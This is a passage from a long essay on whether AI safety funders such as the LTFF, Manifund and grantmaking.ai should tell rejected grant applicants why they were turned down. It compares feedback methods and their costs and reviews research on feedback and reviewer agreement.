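The next report, *Long-Term Future Fund* (December 2021) by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, covered 34 grantees and about $2.1 million, more than twice as much money as the previous one. Bergal attributed its shorter explanations to the larger number of grants and the managers' limited time. She still thought explaining decisions publicly was valuable, but expected to write one sentence about most future grants and more about large or especially interesting ones. Some entries were already that short, including one that gave only the recipient's name, the amount ($8,324) and the purpose, six months of work on a paper about open science and biological risk. A rejected applicant could not learn from such an entry why the fund had made the grant or what had nearly stopped it.

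In the report for January 2022 to April 2023, Bergal and colleagues noted that 52 grantees, whose grants totaled $1.41 million, had opted out of public reports. Zhang pointed out that opt-outs can make a fund look less interested in some areas than it is.

The LTFF has closed, so its reports and grant listings are mainly useful as an archive. For the Transformative AI Fund, EA Funds plans to keep using its public grants database and to publish quarterly reports that break grants down by cause area and size and explain a representative selection of them. It has not promised to explain rejections.

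The LTFF's former managers will oversee the distribution of up to three-quarters of its remaining money, mainly through Habryka's new platform, Lightcone Commons. The platform strongly encourages evaluators to explain their priorities in writing. Its first round was expected to distribute $15–25 million, so evaluators may write far more than the LTFF's managers did in 2019. They can share these explanations with everyone on the platform "besides applicants", who have the most to learn from them.

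Applicants may still learn something about where they ranked. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, evaluators can publish their order of funding priorities, including how much of each recommendation was filled. If a project appeared just below the point where the money ran out, both the applicant and the public would know that it had narrowly missed funding.

### Fictionalised near misses

Payout reports cover successful applications, so the LTFF also published examples from around the funding bar. For a November 2023 post, Parikh and Zhang wrote ten fictional proposals, each based on one to three real applications from roughly the previous three months, and changed the details to protect the applicants. All ten represented projects that the fund had rejected for lack of money, and the managers warned that these were among the best applications it had rejected.

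One of the ten resembles the proposal by our researcher who wants $30,000 for six months of work on deception. The fictional applicant wants $50,000 for nine months to study what language models know and build lie detectors for them. This applicant has two workshop papers, one of which placed in the top three in a competition at a leading machine learning conference. The LTFF had already given them a smaller grant, which went fairly well but didn't produce results in the top 5% for that year.

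Our researcher would learn that the amount she requested wasn't obviously the problem, since she asked for $5,000 a month and the fictional applicant asked for about $5,600. If she has no papers, she would also see an applicant with a stronger record being rejected, though she couldn't be sure that any real applicant had that record, because the example may combine one person's papers with another's earlier grant. She wouldn't learn what would have got the project funded, apart from the fund having more money.

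A 2024 post by the Long-Term Future Fund was harder for applicants to use because it mixed narrow acceptances with narrow rejections and didn't label them. One entry was a $60,000 request for six months of research on deception detection, from someone who had published in major machine learning venues. A reader complained about not knowing which projects had passed. Donors could manage without the labels because they mainly wanted to know what extra money would buy, but an applicant needs the labels to tell whether a stronger record justified asking for twice as much.

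She might have learned less from labels than she hoped, though. A reader of the 2023 post suggested adding grants just above the bar, and was told that these looked much like the ones just below it. Parikh worried that even his unusually strong examples might discourage promising people from applying, but he decided it was better to be transparent.

According to the discussion, the LTFF fairly regularly offered applicants less than they had asked for, to make a project cost-effective enough to fund. But a 20% cut often made the grant less attractive than their other options. Applicants who could manage on less might therefore have benefited from saying so in their proposals.

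### The managers' common reasons

At a public question session in 2020, someone asked the LTFF's managers for their most common reasons for rejection. Leaving aside obvious misfits, Bergal said that most of the projects she turned down wouldn't do enough for the long-term future even if they went well. In a minority of cases, she lacked evidence that the applicant would carry out the project well. She also listed more specific problems that she had seen more than once, including these:

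- The applicant wanted to answer a question that didn't seem important, or planned to study it in an unpromising way.
- The proposal addressed the wrong bottleneck.
- The intended readers probably wouldn't like what the applicant planned to write.
- The project needed exceptional execution, but the applicant had no track record in the area and no references Bergal trusted.
- The applicant's previous research on similar topics wasn't very good.
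- The applicant wanted to do movement-building, but several people had reported bad experiences with them.

Another manager's most common reason for rejecting a project, such as a local recycling charity, was that it had little to do with the long-term future. This manager suspected that people were sending the same proposal to many funders.

A list like this is most useful before someone applies, when they can still check their plan against it. Readers can also ask about points they might have misread. One reader with a physics background asked how Bergal would judge the track record of someone without a PhD in AI safety. She replied that she didn't expect newcomers to have one, and that paying a smart person to find out whether the field suited them was a really good use of money. She looked at how impressive their work was in their own field, what their references said, whether the proposal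 made sense, and how they came across in conversation. Her answer may have reassured other physicists who had ruled themselves out after reading the list.

The list is less helpful after a rejection. Bergal said that a project often seemed like it could be good but wasn't as good as others the fund wanted to support, which gives the applicant nothing specific to fix. Managers' general answers can also conflict. Two years later, Zhang claimed that the usual problem with serious proposals was the applicant's fit for the work, while Bergal had mostly blamed the projects. Both could have been right about the applications they had seen, but someone who read both answers wouldn't know whether to change her plan or look for an experienced collaborator.

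### Kristoffersson's statistics

Publishing the number of rejections for each reason would show applicants how common each one is. The LTFF published acceptance rates, such as 54% (excluding desk rejections) for the December 2021 report. Applicants could use these rates to judge how strong the competition was, but not to learn why they were rejected.

Kristoffersson proposed that funders score every application on several criteria, using numbers or yes or no, and publish the totals. A funder might report, for example, that 30% of applications didn't pursue its AI safety objectives and that it would fund another 20% if it had more money. It could also report how many proposals were too hard to understand or had a flaw in their theory of change (the argument for how a project would achieve its aim). He thought funders could start with a few numbers they already track.

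Suppose a fund receives 200 applications, rejects 160, and records one main reason for each rejection. The numbers below are invented. The last two columns show how likely each reason is for a rejected applicant who is sure her project was in scope, and for one who is also sure her proposal was clear.

| Main reason | Rejections | Any rejected applicant | In scope | In scope and clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
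| Outside the fund's objectives | 48 | 30% | – | – |
| Too hard to understand | 16 | 10% | 14% | – |
| Flaw in the theory of change | 32 | 20% | 29% | 33% |
| Doubts about the applicant | 24 | 15% | 21% | 25% |
| Would fund with more money | 40 | 25% | 36% | 42% |

Our deception researcher could rule out the first reason herself, and could ask two colleagues whether they understood her proposal. If they did, the chance that she was rejected only for lack of money would rise from 25% to 42%. That might persuade her to reapply when the fund has more money. But there would still be a 58% chance that the grantmakers had found a problem with her plan or with her, and she couldn't tell which from the table.

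In practice, an application can do badly on several criteria at once, so the percentages could add up to more than 100 and an applicant couldn't rule out reasons as easily. Asking managers for one main reason for each rejection would solve that, but when several managers vote there may not be one. Separate figures for different kinds of applicant would be more informative, though in a small field they could reveal who had applied.

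The proposal would take little time to carry out. If filling in the scores took a minute per application, 200 applications would take a little over three hours. The totals would also help donors such as Hepburn's, who didn't know that the LTFF was short of money.

Kristoffersson acknowledged that applicants might game the criteria, but argued that if the criteria are good proxies for value, trying to meet them will produce better applications and projects. His argument is more convincing for some criteria than others. An applicant who has to fix her theory of change may well improve the project, but she can also learn to describe the same weak project more persuasively.

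### Public comments on Manifund

On Manifund, regrantors, donors and other users can comment publicly on an applicant's proposal, so applicants can also read comments on competing projects. In 2026 Manifund handled the grants for a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a new public database of AI safety projects. On Manifund's page for the round, a comment on a $50,000 project called Separatrix links to the recommendation behind the grant.

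Public comments on applications come closest to individual feedback, and the applicant can answer a mistaken objection where donors will see her reply. But nobody has to comment on a project they don't want to fund, and reviewers have more reason to explain the grants they recommend. A rejected applicant may therefore find praise for other people's projects but no comments on her own.

If people publicly criticise an applicant's project, another funder or a future employer could find the criticism, and in such a small field they probably know the person who wrote it. In *We're building grantmaking.ai* (2026), the site's team promised to make all applications, reviews and decisions public. When a reader asked about downsides, the team acknowledged that public criticism could harm people and projects, and said it hadn't worked out how to handle negative comments. It was considering having an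 AI system review them, or showing them only to verified funders.

The team had scaled back its plans somewhat by the time the round opened in June. According to *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (2026), applications would be "mostly public", with some sensitive details kept private, and funders could ask to see private comments from reviewers and other funders. This privacy protects applicants from embarrassment, but it probably also hides the frankest criticism from them, which would often be the most useful.

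Public comments can affect the decision as well as explain it. One reader warned that reviewers might anchor on the first few comments or on well-known names, and suggested collecting reviewers' initial views privately. The team had considered hiding reviewers' scores from each other but decided against it for this round. It set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, which should encourage useful comments. Still, an applicant whose project got an unfair first comment might have been better off with a private form letter.

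### Guessing which reason applies

A rejected applicant has to guess which of the published reasons applies to her unless someone comments on her project. This is easy when she can check the facts herself. If a fund announces that it has stopped funding biosecurity or has run out of money, the affected applicants can tell that the reason applies to them, and a private letter would add little.

An applicant will find it much harder to tell which published reason applies to her when that reason is a judgement of her ability or her plan. She presumably thought both were good enough when she applied, so she may pick the reason that requires the least change, such as a shortage of money. A less confident applicant may make the opposite mistake and decide that the grantmakers doubted her, when they would have funded her in a year with more money. More detailed lists don't solve this, because they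 also give applicants more reasons to choose from.

In *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Scott Alexander, who runs a grants programme through his blog, Astral Codex Ten, addressed everyone he had turned down. He wrote that some had good ideas that didn't match the programme's approach to grantmaking, and that a few were "suffering from LLM psychosis", meaning delusions linked to heavy chatbot use. He urged those few to get help, but they were probably the least likely to realise that he meant them.

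## Short standard reasons for each rejected applicant

Funders could spare applicants most of this guessing by telling each one which of the usual reasons applied. A British civil servant who thinks all effective altruist organisations should give feedback has sorted the ways of doing so by how much work they take. Readers of Zhang's 2022 post suggested several more.

### From one sentence to a phone call

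At a minimum, a funder can say how far the application got. In the civil servant's example, the fund writes that the application was complete and in scope, and that it decided against a grant after careful review. The applicant then knows she can bring similar projects to the same fund. Numbers make this more informative. For example, if an employer says that 42 people finished a test and the top 20 got an interview, those 20 know they were in the top half.

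One reader of Zhang's post suggested sending every rejected applicant a list of the ten most common reasons. The fund would explain in a disclaimer why it doesn't give specifics, and add that the real reason is on the list and should be fairly easy to spot, especially with help from someone else who has read the proposal. The grantmaker would only have to check that the list covers the reason. But the applicant would still have to guess, possibly with help from a friend who had already told her the proposal was good.

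Ticking a standard reason takes a funder a few more seconds, and the applicant no longer has to guess why they were rejected. Another reader gave three examples of reasons: the project might well do harm, the application was confusing and nobody had time to work it out, or a better-placed funder had already said no. This reader thought that even "a few more bits" beyond yes or no would be worth the effort. Others added "likely to be low impact" and "other" to the list.

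Learning that something with probability p has happened gives you −log₂ p bits of information, so a rejection from a fund that rejects 80% of applications gives 0.32 bits. Learning which of the five reasons in the invented table of rejection statistics above applied would give another 2.2 bits on average, or about seven times as much. However, bits measure surprise rather than usefulness, and a reason like "other" adds bits without helping the applicant much.

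An applicant who sees her scores by criterion also learns what she did well. The British Civil Service tells job applicants in advance what it will assess, gives them a rubric, and afterwards sends them scores averaged across two to four interviewers. A fund that already scores applications could do something similar with almost no extra work. Our deception researcher might learn that she averaged 2.33, below the bar of 2.5.

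In the discussion of *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, someone who had read grant proposals said that honest feedback would be painful because most proposals were closer to making no sense than to needing one more thing. Another commenter replied that a rating with a public guide to its meaning would be impersonal enough, and that it was paternalistic to protect people from a one-star rating.

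An applicant can learn what to change from a few written sentences. In another of the civil servant's examples, the fund says that it understood the idea but not who would carry it out, and that it would like to know more about the team if the applicant reapplies. This wording recognises that she may have a good team and have forgotten to describe it. Some organisations reportedly give feedback partly so that applicants can correct such mistakes.

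Calls take the most time, so funders could offer them only to applicants who came close to being funded and want one. Beckstead could imagine a partly standardised process for these near misses at the Future Fund. If 50 of its 1,600 rejected applicants had been near misses, half-hour calls with all of them would have taken 25 hours.

Applicants who narrowly miss funding may also gain the most from hearing that they were close. *AI exposes what grant review really measures* (Trattner and LaRosa, 2026) describes a study of early-career Dutch researchers whose nearly identical review scores fell just above or below a funding threshold. Over the next eight years, those just above the threshold received more than twice as much further funding, partly because those just below it were less likely to apply again. The study didn't test whether feedback would have changed this.

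### TripleByte's tick boxes

TripleByte, the recruiting company whose experience of legal risk was reassuring, combined ticked reasons with written advice. Its former interviewer described the method to Beckstead roughly as follows:

1. The company wrote a passage about each common weakness and refined the wording to be helpful and inoffensive.
2. During an interview, the interviewer ticked boxes such as "this candidate used their debugger poorly".
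3. Each ticked box inserted its passage into the candidate's email, with links to material on, for example, using a debugger well.
4. The email also gave the candidate's scores on different parts of the interview, and interviewers could add their own comments.

The former interviewer estimated that ticking the boxes would take a fund 30 seconds per applicant. When in doubt, TripleByte's interviewers ticked more boxes, because the email presented the passages as things that might be helpful to read. The interviewer suggested that a fund rank its passages by how much they mattered to the decision, because an applicant who received five unranked passages might fix the four that hardly mattered.

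Suppose our researcher's fund used this system, and its grantmakers ticked "full evaluation", "near miss", "access to models not shown" and "unclear what is new". Her letter might read:

> Thank you for applying for $30,000 to study how to detect deception in language models. We have decided not to fund this application. Your project was in scope and we evaluated it in full, but it fell just below our funding bar. Our main doubt was whether you would be able to use the models or data your plan depends on. A note from whoever controls access, or a small pilot on an open model, would have helped. We also couldn't tell what the project would add to published work. A paragraph on the two or three closest papers is usually enough to show this. We chose these reasons from a standard set. They cover what mattered most to us but not everything we discussed, so fixing both points would not guarantee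 a grant. You are welcome to apply again, but we can't discuss this decision further.

Software could take the amount and the topic from the application form. Whoever had doubts about the project should tick the boxes. In this case the lead grantmaker gave the project +4, so the colleagues who gave +2 and +1 know better why it was rejected. If only the lead grantmaker ticked the boxes, the letter might list minor quibbles that didn't affect the decision.

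### The hours for 1,600 rejections

The time per letter matters a great deal at the Future Fund's scale. The table's last column shows the LTFF, a smaller fund, for comparison. According to *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA*, the LTFF desk-rejected 611 of its last 1,000 applications and approved 30, so it rejected at most 359 after a fuller evaluation.

| Time per letter | What it might pay for | 1,600 letters | 359 letters |
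|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | Individual feedback | 800 hours | 180 hours |
| 5 minutes | A few sentences | 133 hours | 30 hours |
| 30 seconds | Ticked boxes | 13 hours | 3 hours |

Thirteen hours is less than two working days, so a fund that has its passages ready can't really blame a lack of time. But somebody has to write the passages first. Suppose a fund needs 20 of them and each takes two hours, including comments from a colleague and a lawyer. That is 40 hours of work before the first letter goes out. Ticking boxes saves four and a half minutes per letter compared with five minutes of fresh writing, so the fund makes up the 40 hours after about 530 letters.

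The Future Fund would have reached that point in its first open call. The LTFF, with around 900 applications a year, would have needed more than a year and a half to reach it if it wrote only to people it had fully evaluated. Small funds could avoid most of this work by sharing a set of passages.

### Does prewritten text solve the wording problem?

The five-minute figure holds only if grantmakers can write a few sentences quickly. Shlegeris objected that wording them carefully takes time, especially if the grantmaker asks other people to check them.

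I think this is more of an argument for prewritten text than against it.

If a carefully worded letter takes 20 minutes, ticking boxes instead saves 19.5 minutes per letter, which makes up for the 40 hours of preparation after about 120 letters. The fund does the careful work only once and can check it as thoroughly as it likes.

Choosing a harsh reason is uncomfortable even when the text is prewritten. A grantmaker still has to tick "we doubted that you could do this", which Zhang thought was the usual problem with serious proposals, and the applicant may be hurt however well the paragraph is written. A grantmaker who dreads that reaction could tick "unclear what is new" instead, and the applicant would get the wrong reason. A fund could discourage this by having a second person compare one letter in twenty with the internal notes.

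For rejections based on several small doubts, a fund could write a passage to explain this and warn that resolving one or two of them probably wouldn't be enough.

Standard letters may do little to make applicants feel respected. In the discussion of *Grantmakers should give more feedback*, a fund manager expected automated feedback to be mildly useful but doubted it would seem warm. The manager thought warmth mostly comes from a credible sign that somebody is willing to spend time on your concerns, and visible automation weakens that sign. Adding one handwritten sentence might help, but it would bring back some of the wording problem.

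### A fixed bar or a ranking

A fund can explain rejections more easily when it judges each application against a fixed bar. An organiser who has selected participants for AI Safety Camp contrasts this with having applicants compete for a limited number of places.

With a fixed bar, the organiser spends the most time on borderline cases and doesn't finish with an application until the reason for the decision is clear. Writing the reason down then takes little extra work. In a competition, the organiser skims the list for the strongest candidates and reads those closely. Most of the others fail because they don't stand out. A few give a bad impression that the organiser can't quite explain and would have to investigate before accepting them. The organiser recommends telling everyone how strong the competition was and what it took to get in.

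A commenter disagreed, arguing that evaluators should decide what they are looking for and then measure it. The organiser conceded that good evaluation is sometimes possible, for instance when hiring for a specific role.

If a fund accepts every project that scores at least as high as a fixed bar, how far a rejected project fell short doesn't depend on who else applied. If the fund has a fixed number of grants, it accepts only the highest-scoring projects. Our researcher, with her score of 2.33, might then be rejected in March when the other applicants are strong and funded in June when they are weak, without changing her proposal. The reason for the March rejection would be other people's proposals, which the fund can't show her.

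AI safety funders use both systems, and some mix them. The LTFF had a bar that moved with its finances. In *The Grant Decision Boundary*, its 2024 post on borderline cases, the fund told donors that extra money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality. Applicants were therefore competing to some extent with proposals the fund hadn't received yet. The Transformative AI Fund also makes rolling decisions, so it probably needs some kind of bar.

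The 2026 grantmaking.ai round is closer to a competition. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* describes a fixed $1 million for grants of $5,000 to $50,000, enough for 20 to 200 projects.

*Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* explains that at Lightcone Commons and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each evaluator submits an order of priority, and funders choose which evaluators to follow and in what proportion. A project can go unfunded because funders allocated little money to the evaluator who favored it most. The applicant can't fix that, but she would benefit from knowing it. The most honest feedback these funders can give with little effort is probably the project's position in the ranking, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund has reportedly given some applicants in rough form.

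Competitive funders could also include boxes for reasons that have little to do with quality. When Astral Codex Ten turned down 612 of 654 applications in 2025, Alexander explained that he sometimes couldn't evaluate a good idea well enough to feel comfortable funding it, or had complicated conflicts of interest. An applicant who was told that one of these reasons applied to her would know to submit the same proposal to other funders.

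### What public research funders send back

Some public funders give reasons to far more people than any AI safety funder does. The US National Institutes of Health has long sent applicants a "summary statement" with reviewers' critiques and scores, including for many applications the review panel didn't discuss.

Innovate UK funds businesses as part of UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder. A commenter on *Grantmakers should give more feedback* said that up to five anonymous assessors score each application, and that applicants get the scores and comments whether or not they succeed. The commenter thought this gave applicants a reasonable idea of whether to resubmit, find better evidence or give up. *Rebuilding the Assessment System* (Salter and Salandra, 2026) reports that thousands of businesses apply each year, and that the questions, criteria and scores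 have changed little since the early 2000s.

Passing on the comments takes little extra work because reviewers already write them to inform the decision. Finding people to write them takes much more, and the workload is growing. According to Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI*, applications to UKRI rose by more than 80% in seven years while the number of grants halved. Those figures imply that the success rate fell by over 70%. Across 12 funders worldwide, applications rose 57% between the launch of ChatGPT and late 2025, according to RoRI's *AI agents pose existential threat to research funding*.

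Comments can also encourage people to reapply, which creates more work. A UKRI spokesperson defended limits on resubmission in Times Higher Education's *Beware ‘one strike and you’re out’ submission rule, UKRI warned*, saying that using assessment to improve applications puts extra pressure on assessors. In a call for a cybersecurity network, UKRI refused uninvited resubmissions of projects already submitted to any funder. Under such a rule, an applicant who learns exactly what was wrong with her proposal may still be unable to submit a corrected version. Salmon (2026) writes in *The challenges of grant assessment reform* that limits on resubmission are fairly common but can still cause "enormous controversy".

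An AI safety fund that started giving reasons could reduce this problem by saying in each letter whether it wants to see the project again, as Open Philanthropy did with "revise and resubmit".

In September 2026, UKRI announced eight measures to help halve processing times by 2031, including a test of desk rejections by staff. Applicants rejected this way would receive no reviewers' comments.

### Has any AI safety funder tried it?

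No AI safety funder appears to have publicly adopted reasons ticked from a list or AI-drafted feedback in 2025 or 2026. EA Funds had earlier considered something similar and worked with Manifund on a dashboard for communicating with grantees. The manager who doubted that automated feedback would seem warm hoped to add some high-level feedback within the year, but called this a prediction, not a commitment. When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund in August 2026, it didn't mention giving individual applicants reasons.

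Applicants can get AI feedback without a funder's help. *Addressing a grant evaluation bottleneck in EA* introduces Graev, which gives feedback on draft proposals before people submit them. It includes a "Red Team Attack" and a budget check, and over 100 people tried it in its first five days. Manifund built Manival, which uses a language model to score projects from 0 to 10 on criteria the user chooses and can simulate a particular grantmaker's thinking. These tools can find weaknesses in a proposal, but they have no access to a fund's deliberations, so applicants can't learn from them why the fund rejected it.

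A fund could get around this by giving a language model the grantmakers' notes and asking for a tactful letter. If checking each letter took two minutes, checking 1,600 would take about 53 hours. The grantmaker would have to check that the letter left out anything referees had said in confidence and didn't replace several vague doubts with one neat reason.

A British project is testing something close to this. The Open University's *KMi nets £106k UKRI grant* describes a 12-month trial of language models in several reviewing roles, including one that combines other reviewers' opinions. The team aimed to produce a blueprint for funders by October 2026.

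### When AI makes the decision

Drafting rejection letters is much less contentious than deciding whom to reject. CRANE, a UKRI-supported network for cybersecurity research, learned this in 2026 when it offered about £580,000 for pilot projects. CRANE (2026) said in its call for proposals that it might use AI tools in the initial assessment, but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a panel would make the final ranking decisions.

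CRANE then used AI to reject half of the proposals before anyone had read them, according to Times Higher Education's *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics were dismayed, and Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026) reported on 5 October that CRANE would look at all the applications again.

CRANE had warned applicants about AI, but they could reasonably have expected a person to read proposals of up to 4,000 words. CRANE also lost much of the time it had saved, because it had to redo the review. Better rejection letters probably wouldn't have prevented the backlash, because the academics objected to how CRANE had made its decisions.

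The "la Caixa" Foundation in Barcelona screens biomedical proposals more cautiously. Its algorithms look for proposals with little chance of success, and its reviewers check the ones they flag. *When AI rejects your grant proposal* reports that the algorithms flagged 122 of 714 proposals in one round, and that reviewers put 46 of them back into the competition because they thought those proposals deserved a proper assessment.

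*AI assisted pre-screening of biomedical research proposals*, a paper on the foundation's pilot, warns that an algorithm may agree with past reviewers because it has copied their biases, for instance against people who aren't native English speakers. AI-drafted feedback could be biased in the same way if a model picked the reason "hard to understand" too often for applicants writing in a second language.

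Coefficient Giving already filters submissions to Project Tailwind automatically and doesn't promise everyone a reply. If the filter wrongly flags a founder's proposal as AI-generated, she may never find out. An automatic message could tell her that the filter flagged her proposal and let her request a human check. Some spammers would request one too, so the funder might have to limit each person to one check.

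## Evidence on whether feedback helps rejected applicants

Even an automatic letter is worth sending only if it helps applicants make better decisions. Van der Holst thought knowing why he was rejected would either stop him from reapplying or improve his next proposal, while Zhang doubted that quick comments change much. The reasons also need to be reliable, because an applicant who fixes a problem that only one grantmaker saw may have wasted her time.

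### What funders have measured

No AI safety funder appears to have published how many of its rejected applicants reapply, how they fare later, or what they think of the reasons they receive. Open Philanthropy's *Managing funder-grantee dynamics responsibly* describes a periodic survey with an option to answer anonymously, but it goes to grantees rather than rejected applicants.

The closest figures come from MATS, a fellowship that places about 120 people per cohort with AI safety mentors. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that 569 of roughly 2,200 applicants for summer 2026, or 26%, had applied before. Many people evidently try again, but this figure doesn't show what share of earlier rejected applicants came back. MATS has also surveyed its alumni, but that survey leaves out applicants who never got in.

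Rejected applicants are hard to survey. When GiveWell asked people about its grant investigations in 2025, only five of the 22 contacts whose investigations hadn't led to a grant replied, compared with 75 of the other 100. Some foundations pay more attention to the applicants they reject. The Paul Hamlyn Foundation's *Grantee and Applicant Perception Report (2025)* (2026), for example, uses a Center for Effective Philanthropy survey of both grantees and applicants. But such surveys measure what applicants think of a funder, and an applicant can appreciate a kind letter without learning anything from it.

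Applicants often don't appreciate the letter either. Most of the Esmée Fairbairn Foundation's unsuccessful applicants didn't find its feedback helpful. In a survey of 233 early-career researchers who had applied to the Wellcome Trust, a British medical research funder, most had received reviewers' written comments. Of the successful applicants, 51% called the comments extremely valuable, compared with only 10% of the unsuccessful ones. Disappointment at being rejected probably explains some of that gap.

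Half of the unsuccessful Wellcome applicants applied for funding again at the next opportunity, to Wellcome or elsewhere. In interviews, applicants were more inclined to persist if they felt they could act on the criticisms. They didn't feel this way when told to find a different supervisor or build a stronger publication record. Some received the rejection before the comments and said this made them want to change direction. These are plausible accounts of how feedback affects applicants, but the researchers had no comparison group of similar applicants who never got comments.

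### Studies that compare feedback with no feedback

The largest relevant comparison is *Learning from Feedback* (Howell 2017), which covers 4,328 ventures in 87 American competitions where founders of new companies pitch to judges. In 34 of the competitions, ventures received an email with their overall rank and their rank on criteria such as team and technology. In the other 53, they learned only whether they had won, apart from occasional unstructured comments.

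Weaker ventures fail more often anyway, so Howell compared the survival gap between low-ranked and high-ranked losers in competitions where ventures learned their rank with the same gap in competitions where they didn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of low-ranked and 40% of high-ranked losers survive when they don't know their rank, and that 24% and 42% survive when they do. Knowing their rank then widens the gap from 10 points to 18, an effect of 8 points.

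Howell also found an effect of about eight percentage points. Learning of a low rank raised the abandonment rate by 13%, from an average of 66%, and most of the effect came within six months. Women responded more than twice as strongly as men. Learning their rank also seemed to encourage losers who had come close to winning at least as much as it discouraged the weakest.

Whether founders got feedback depended on which judging software the organisers used, not on random assignment. The organisers didn't advertise the feedback, so founders couldn't have chosen a competition for it. Howell found that ventures with and without feedback were similar, and she got similar results from several other methods. Her measure of survival is cruder, since it counts a venture as alive if LinkedIn showed at least one employee besides the founder.

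Whether those founders were right to quit depends on how accurately the judges ranked them. In Howell's data, rank predicted later investment and hiring, and none of the low-ranked ventures that didn't know their rank became highly successful. She concluded that the feedback probably did little social harm. AI safety funders can't yet conclude the same about their own feedback, because nobody has shown that their scores predict which projects succeed. Howell's ventures also had an average of 17 judges each, while our deception researcher's 2.33 is the average of three people's scores. Founders in her study responded less to feedback when there were fewer judges.

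Wagner tested written feedback in a randomised experiment, though on people who had already been accepted. The Innovation Growth Lab, which collects trials of innovation policy, lists the experiment, which covered 88 start-up teams that had entered an accelerator and received $40,000. A random half also got written feedback on their business plans. Those teams raised $15,000 more on average than the others and were more likely to survive. According to SSTI, an American innovation policy organisation, Wagner judged survival four years later by whether a company was still active on the internet.

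This is the best evidence that written feedback can improve a project, because the teams that got it were chosen at random. But with only 44 teams in each group, a few large investments could have changed the average a lot. The teams also had money to act on the advice, while a rejected researcher may have to take another job before she can rerun a pilot.

*Performance feedback in competitive product development*, a study of 4,294 logo design contests, finds that feedback reduces participation but improves later entries. A designer can revise a logo within days and see whether the client likes it better. A researcher may wait months for another decision, and she loses much more work than a designer would if she misreads the first one.

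In a randomised trial with 553 science and technology start-ups, founders given short, intensive training were more likely to shut down and did so sooner, but those who carried on raised more money. Training is a much bigger intervention than a letter, but this trial and Howell's similar results together suggest that information can help some people by getting them to stop. A funder that looked only for better resubmissions would miss that part of the benefit.

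### Studies that measure only rejection

Research on near misses usually compares funded applicants with unfunded ones, so it doesn't test whether feedback helps. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) studied junior scientists who applied to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1990 and 2005. It compared 623 whose scores fell just short of funding with 561 who narrowly succeeded. The two groups had been alike on all 11 characteristics the researchers checked, including publications and citations.

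The researchers estimated that one near miss had a 12.6% chance of driving a scientist out of the NIH system permanently within ten years. Over the first five years, 16.1% of papers by the near-miss scientists who stayed were among the most cited 5% in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for the narrow winners.

The researchers tested whether the near misses did better only because the weaker ones had left. They removed enough narrow winners to equalise the dropout rates, choosing people with many papers but few highly cited ones, and the near misses still did better. Changes of topic, institution or collaborators didn't explain the difference either, so the researchers suggested that the setback may have led people to try harder.

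None of this isolates the effect of feedback, because both groups would normally have received reviewers' critiques from the NIH. The study suggests that some people leave after a narrow rejection even when they receive detailed critiques, but it doesn't show whether more would have left without them. The same limitation applies to the finding that Dutch researchers applied less often after just missing a grant.

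AI safety applicants could well be more likely to leave than the NIH near misses. Those near misses received on average only $0.29 million less NIH funding over the next five years than the narrow winners, whose grants averaged $1.3 million, so many must have found other NIH money. An independent researcher without a university salary has fewer chances to recover. Wang and colleagues also caution that they can't say how far their findings apply to people who weren't near misses.

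### Would another grantmaker give the same reason?

Zhang had the impression that the LTFF's managers usually agreed, especially about top grants. He suspected that their agreement with good grantmakers elsewhere was similar but probably lower. Research funders have measured such agreement, and most of the results are less encouraging.

*Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (Pier, Brauer and colleagues, 2018) recreated the NIH's review process with 43 reviewers and 25 applications. The reviewers didn't agree in their scores or written critiques, and the result of a review seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the proposal. The disagreement over critiques matters most here because a feedback letter would contain them.

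Discussing grant applications made reviewers agree more with their own panel, but not with other panels. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within a panel rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05.

This could explain some of the agreement Zhang saw. If the LTFF worked like the ARM Fund, colleagues read the lead grantmaker's write-up before adding their own scores. They might have agreed with that write-up but reached a different view if someone else had written it.

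The proposals in this experiment were all fairly good. Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* reports that the NIH had funded some of them at once and the rest after revision. Reviewers have more trouble agreeing on which of two proposals is better when both are good than when they differ widely in quality. But a larger experiment, in which 412 scientists reviewed 48 NIH proposals, half of them unfunded, also found low agreement on every criterion.

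*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. It measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications, which was between 0.18 and 0.29 for a single review. The funders would have needed 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability. At one funder, reliability was low partly because the scores were all close together, which lowers this measure even when reviewers differ little.

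Stable habits such as harsh scoring accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. A bad review therefore probably reflected the reviewer's reaction to that particular proposal rather than general strictness, which makes it harder to guess what the next reviewer will think.

*Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* finds high agreement between reviewers in a large European Union fellowship and training programme, where usually three experts assessed each proposal. So low agreement isn't inevitable, although differences in methods make it hard to compare the programmes directly.

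Reviewers also agree less about stronger applications. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* found that pairs of reviewers agreed on whether to fund an application 81–82% of the time for poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the time for the top ones. This is roughly the opposite of Zhang's impression. Part of the gap arises because two reviewers who each favour only a few applications will often favour different ones. But the result suggests that reasons for rejection are least reliable for near misses, the applicants who would otherwise gain the most from them.

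### How a precise letter could mislead

If one review has reliability r, the average of k independent reviews has reliability

R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is 0.23, as at Norway's research council, three reviewers give a reliability (R) of 0.47. Suppose a fund with that reliability accepts the top 20% of applications and its scores follow a bell curve. If three new reviewers scored the same unchanged applications, a project that had just missed the cutoff would have about a 31% chance of acceptance, and so would one that had just cleared it.

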